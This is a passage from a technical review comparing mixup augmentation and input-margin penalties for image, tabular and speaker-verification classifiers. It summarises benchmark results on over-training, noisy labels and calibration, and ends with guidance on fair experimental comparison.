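| ResNet-50 | 23.5% | 23.3% | 23.6% | 22.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 22.1% | 21.5% | 22.0% | 20.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.2% | 20.7% | 21.3% | 20.1% |

Plain training gained nothing from the extra epochs, whereas mixup gained between 0.6 and 1.2 points.

*OpenMixup* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a later benchmark, covers more kinds of images and averages three runs per result. The next table gives the accuracy of a smaller and a larger network on each dataset. CUB-200 contains bird species, Aircraft contains aircraft models, iNaturalist contains plants and animals, and Places205 contains scenes.

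| Dataset | Smaller network, plain | Smaller network, mixup | Larger network, plain | Larger network, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 300 epochs | 71.83% | 71.72% | 78.91% | 80.60% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 61.68% | 63.86% | 65.04% | 66.36% |
| CUB-200 | 77.68% | 78.39% | 83.01% | 84.58% |
| Aircraft | 80.23% | 79.52% | 85.10% | 85.18% |
| iNaturalist 2017 | 60.23% | 61.22% | 63.70% | 66.27% |
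| Places205 | 59.63% | 59.33% | 63.10% | 63.01% |

Mixup lowered accuracy in four of the twelve comparisons, by at most 0.7 points. Three of those four involved ResNet-18, the smallest network compared. This fits the result on spoken commands, where mixup helped VGG-11 but hurt the smaller LeNet. The larger network didn't benefit on Places205 either, so network size doesn't fully explain the losses. Li and colleagues tried six values of α for mixup but did no comparable search for plain training, so the smallest gains are doubtful.

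Accuracy on ImageNet also rose for two vision transformers, from 75.66% to 77.72% for DeiT-S and from 80.21% to 81.01% for Swin-T. In Khazem's 2026 comparison, mixup raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points on the CIFAR datasets, though from a weak baseline.

Results on tabular data are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks on six datasets, and mixup lowered the error on five and left it unchanged on the sixth. The largest gains came where plain training had done very badly. On Arcene, mixup reduced the error from 57.6% to 48.0%, but Arcene has only two classes, so plain training did worse than random guessing. On Iris, mixup reduced the error from 21.3% to 17.3%, whereas Sohn and colleagues reached 4.4% with plain logistic regression and found that mixup raised the error. Zhang and colleagues trained for only ten epochs, which may explain their high errors.

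### Training for too long

*Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* reports that the test accuracy of mixup networks can peak and then decline if training goes on long enough, and that the decline is worse on smaller datasets. The paper attributes the decline to noise in the mixed labels, because an averaged label may not give the right probabilities for a blended input. The network learns the useful patterns first and fits this noise later.

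The benchmark by Li and colleagues contains some support for this. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 for separate runs of different lengths.

| Epochs | ResNet-18, plain | ResNet-18, mixup | ResNeXt-50, plain | ResNeXt-50, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76.42% | 78.52% | 79.37% | 81.18% |
| 400 | 77.73% | 79.34% | 80.24% | 82.54% |
| 800 | 78.04% | 79.12% | 81.09% | 82.10% |
| 1,200 | 78.55% | 79.24% | 81.32% | 81.77% |

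On ResNeXt-50, mixup's test accuracy peaks at 400 epochs and falls 0.8 points by 1,200, while plain training keeps improving. Mixup's lead over plain training shrinks from 1.8 points at 200 epochs to under 0.5. On ResNet-18 the lead also shrinks, but mainly because plain training catches up. CutMix declines far more on ResNeXt-50, from 81.52% to 77.17%, which is 4 points below plain training.

On CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many images per class as CIFAR-100, both networks were most accurate with mixup at 1,200 epochs. Training can also be too short for mixup to help. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, Swin-T was 1.6 points less accurate with mixup than without it, but after 600 epochs it was 2.4 points more accurate.

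### Few samples and wrong labels

Elsayed and colleagues' penalty helped most when training data were scarce. They trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, and the penalty's advantage grew as the subsets shrank. With 68 digits, the $l_\infty$ version was about 3.7 points more accurate than cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the $l_1$ version gained 2.5 points both with 5% of the data (2,250 images) and with 1% (450 images).

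They also replaced some training labels with random wrong ones. With 80% of the MNIST labels wrong, the $l_2$ penalty reached 96.4% accuracy and cross-entropy 93.9%. Such high accuracy is possible because the true label is still the most common one. A digit keeps its true label 20% of the time and gets each of the nine wrong labels about 9% of the time. On CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, the $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ versions gained 4 to 10 points.

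A plausible reason is that the penalty discourages tight boundaries around individual images, and a network can fit a mislabelled image among correctly labelled neighbours only by drawing such a boundary. But penalties applied only at the input did worse in every test than penalties applied at several layers, so much of the benefit may come from margins inside the network.

The best norm also varied. The $l_\infty$ version was among the best on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images but slightly worse than cross-entropy on mislabelled MNIST digits, so a user would have to choose the norm using validation data. For each subset size on MNIST, all methods trained on the same random draw, so we can't tell from the results how much the advantage depends on the draw.

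Mixup's gains with wrong labels were larger, although the experiments aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and included dropout, which switches off random units during training. Dropout was then the leading remedy for wrong labels. The table gives two test errors for each method, the lowest at any epoch and the error at the end of training.

| Labels replaced | Plain training | Dropout | Mixup | Mixup and dropout |
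|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.7%, 16.6% | 8.8%, 10.4% | 5.9%, 6.4% | 6.2%, 6.2% |
| 50% | 18.8%, 44.6% | 14.1%, 15.5% | 11.3%, 12.7% | 10.9%, 10.9% |
| 80% | 36.5%, 73.9% | 30.9%, 35.1% | 25.3%, 30.9% | 24.0%, 24.8% |

With half the labels replaced, the plainly trained network reproduced more than 99% of the replaced labels by the end of training, while the mixup network reproduced about 14%. Stopping early would have prevented much of the damage to plain training, since its error was 18.8% at its best epoch and 44.6% at the end. It is therefore fairer to compare each method's lowest error, and mixup's is still 7.5 points lower. However, finding the best epoch requires validation data, and the researchers took these errors from the test set.

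### Which errors mixup corrects

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation* that mixup does no more than ordinary regularisation in linear regression. A weighted average of two samples contains no information that the samples lacked. Mixed samples lie closer to the average of the data, so adding them has the same effect as a stronger penalty on large weights.

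For image networks, they trained nine copies with different random seeds and separated two kinds of error. Majority error is the share of test images that most copies get wrong. Instability is how often a single copy disagrees with the majority. The CIFAR-10 results follow.

| Training | Average accuracy | Majority error | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.33% | 9.61% | 7.97% |
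| With tuned weight penalty | 91.23% | 6.55% | 5.50% |
| Weight penalty and mixing within classes | 91.59% | 6.55% | 4.96% |
| Weight penalty and mixup | 92.44% | 5.71% | 4.75% |

Tuning the weight penalty produced three quarters of the total improvement. Mixup added another 1.2 points, and only mixing between classes reduced the majority error further. On MNIST, tuning the weight penalty alone gave 98.31% test accuracy, slightly better than the 98.21% with mixup added.

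Wu and colleagues then looked at individual CIFAR-10 images. Mixup corrected many images that plain training had misclassified confidently, with a wide gap between the network's two highest probabilities. Mixing only images of the same class did not have this effect. Mixup also widened the gap for images that plain training had classified correctly but with a narrow gap.

So mixup seems to change what a network learns about the differences between classes, as well as making training more stable. But the networks were poorly trained. In the same paper, this architecture reached 96.13% accuracy with standard image augmentation and no mixup, so better training might have removed many of the errors that mixup corrected.

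### Using both methods

*FIXED* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) combines a margin penalty with mixup for domain generalisation, where the test images differ in style from all the training images. The PACS dataset has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. A network trains on three of the styles and is tested on the fourth.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the four choices of test style, with and without Elsayed and colleagues' penalty. DANN trains a network to extract features that don't reveal the style.

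| Training | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 81.22% | 82.46% |
| Mixup | 80.94% | 83.32% |
| DANN | 81.46% | 83.30% |

Mixup slightly lowered accuracy on its own but raised it by 0.9 points when added to the penalty. Lu and colleagues attribute this to label conflict. A cartoon of one animal may resemble a painting of another, so blends of different styles often land near the wrong class. A wider margin leaves more room between the classes. The full FIXED method, which mixes DANN's features instead of the images and adds the penalty, reached 85.74% accuracy.

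The penalty helped DANN almost as much as it helped mixup, so the benefit isn't specific to mixing. Without the penalty, mixup was also less accurate than plain training on two other image benchmarks, by 0.6 and 0.9 points, but it was more accurate by 0.3 to 5.4 points on three benchmarks for classifying human activities from motion sensor data.

*Margin-Mixup* (Thienpondt, Madhu and Demuynck, 2023) combines mixup with ArcFace's angular margin. The task is speaker verification, deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, even when someone else is talking in the background. ArcFace adds its margin to the angle of a single true class, but a blend of two voices has two true classes. *Margin-Mixup* therefore divides the margin between them in the same proportion as the voices. With a margin of 0.2 radians (11.5°) and a 70:30 blend, the first speaker's angle gets 8.0° and the second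 speaker's gets 3.4°.

They measured the equal error rate, the error at the setting where the system accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine speakers. On recordings with two overlapping voices, the rate fell from 21.11% to 11.85% for a ResNet-34, with similar results for two other networks. On recordings of one voice, it rose from 0.63% to 0.66%. Raising α from 0.2 to 1 lowered the rate for two voices to 8.93% but raised it for one voice to 1.12%.

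Mixing the recordings but not the labels or margin lowered the error rate on two-voice recordings only to 17.65%, so most of the gain came from mixing the labels and margin. Since the test recordings were also blends of two voices, the gain probably comes more from training on similar input than from a generally better boundary.

### Calibration

Plain training tends to make networks overconfident, and mixup's soft labels counteract this. Thulasidasan and colleagues found in 2019 that mixup networks were much better calibrated than plainly trained ones, and that mixing only the inputs didn't give the same benefit.

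Mixup can also make a network underconfident. Carratino and colleagues proved that mixup, on average, pulls every input and label towards the mean of the training set. At α = 1, the image with the larger share of a mix makes up 0.75 of it on average. With ten equally common classes, the label then gives that image's class an average probability of 0.775. A network that gave its predictions on unaltered test images the same probability and was right 95% of the time would be underconfident by 17.5 percentage points. A real network may well give unaltered images a higher probability than blends.

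Temperature scaling, a single correction applied after training, can remove much of a network's overconfidence or underconfidence, so the comparison should include it. Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that mixup networks were usually less well calibrated than plainly trained ones after such a correction. Temperature scaling also removed most of MaCS's advantage. Mixup's better calibration therefore matters mainly to users who don't correct the probabilities afterwards.

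In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) combined mixup with distillation, in which a small student network learns from the probabilities that a larger teacher assigns. The teacher never trained on blends, but the student learned from the teacher's predictions on them. They report higher accuracy on the CIFAR datasets and ImageNet, and about a tenfold reduction in overconfidence relative to their baseline. The student also inherited some of its calibration from the teacher, so that reduction can't be attributed to mixup alone.

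Calibration needs a separate check when training with the input-margin penalty. The usual shortcut treats the gradient norm as a constant, which raises the logits of correctly classified samples and could make the probabilities more extreme.

### Designing a fair comparison

Plain training should get as much tuning as the method under test. At a minimum, each should be tried with several strengths of weight decay, since using a single value for both accounted for more than a quarter of mixup's apparent gain on the 18-layer network. If the method has extra settings, such as α or the target margin, plain training can use the same number of trial runs to tune its learning rate and weight decay.

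No single training length is fair to every method. On ImageNet, mixup improves a ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.2 points with 90 epochs of training and by 1.5 points with 200. It is better to try several training lengths for each method, such as 200, 400 and 800 epochs on CIFAR, and choose the one that does best on validation images. For a margin penalty, the comparison should also account for computing time. Elsayed and colleagues' loss made each ImageNet training step take 1.6 times as long, so the comparison should include plain training with 1.6 times as many epochs.

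Each method should be trained with several random seeds because most of the differences in accuracy are small. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Wu and colleagues, accuracy varied by 0.15 to 0.32 points between runs. If the standard deviation is 0.2 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 0.16 points, so a gain of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance. With ten runs each, the standard error falls to 0.09 points. Experiments on small datasets should also use a new training subset for each run, and experiments with wrong labels should use a new set of label errors.

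Wrong validation labels make it harder to compare methods. If 80% of them are wrong at random, a network's measured accuracy changes only a ninth as much as its true accuracy. A real advantage of 2.5 points then appears as 0.3 points, while the standard error with 5,000 validation images is almost 0.6 points. Ranking two methods this way would be little better than guessing, so experimenters need either a much larger validation set or a small one with checked labels.

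Testing a combination requires training four versions of the classifier, with neither method, with each alone and with both, and tuning all four. Lu and colleagues' table has this layout. Without the row for plain training, the penalty's effect on mixup would have looked like evidence that the two methods work particularly well together.
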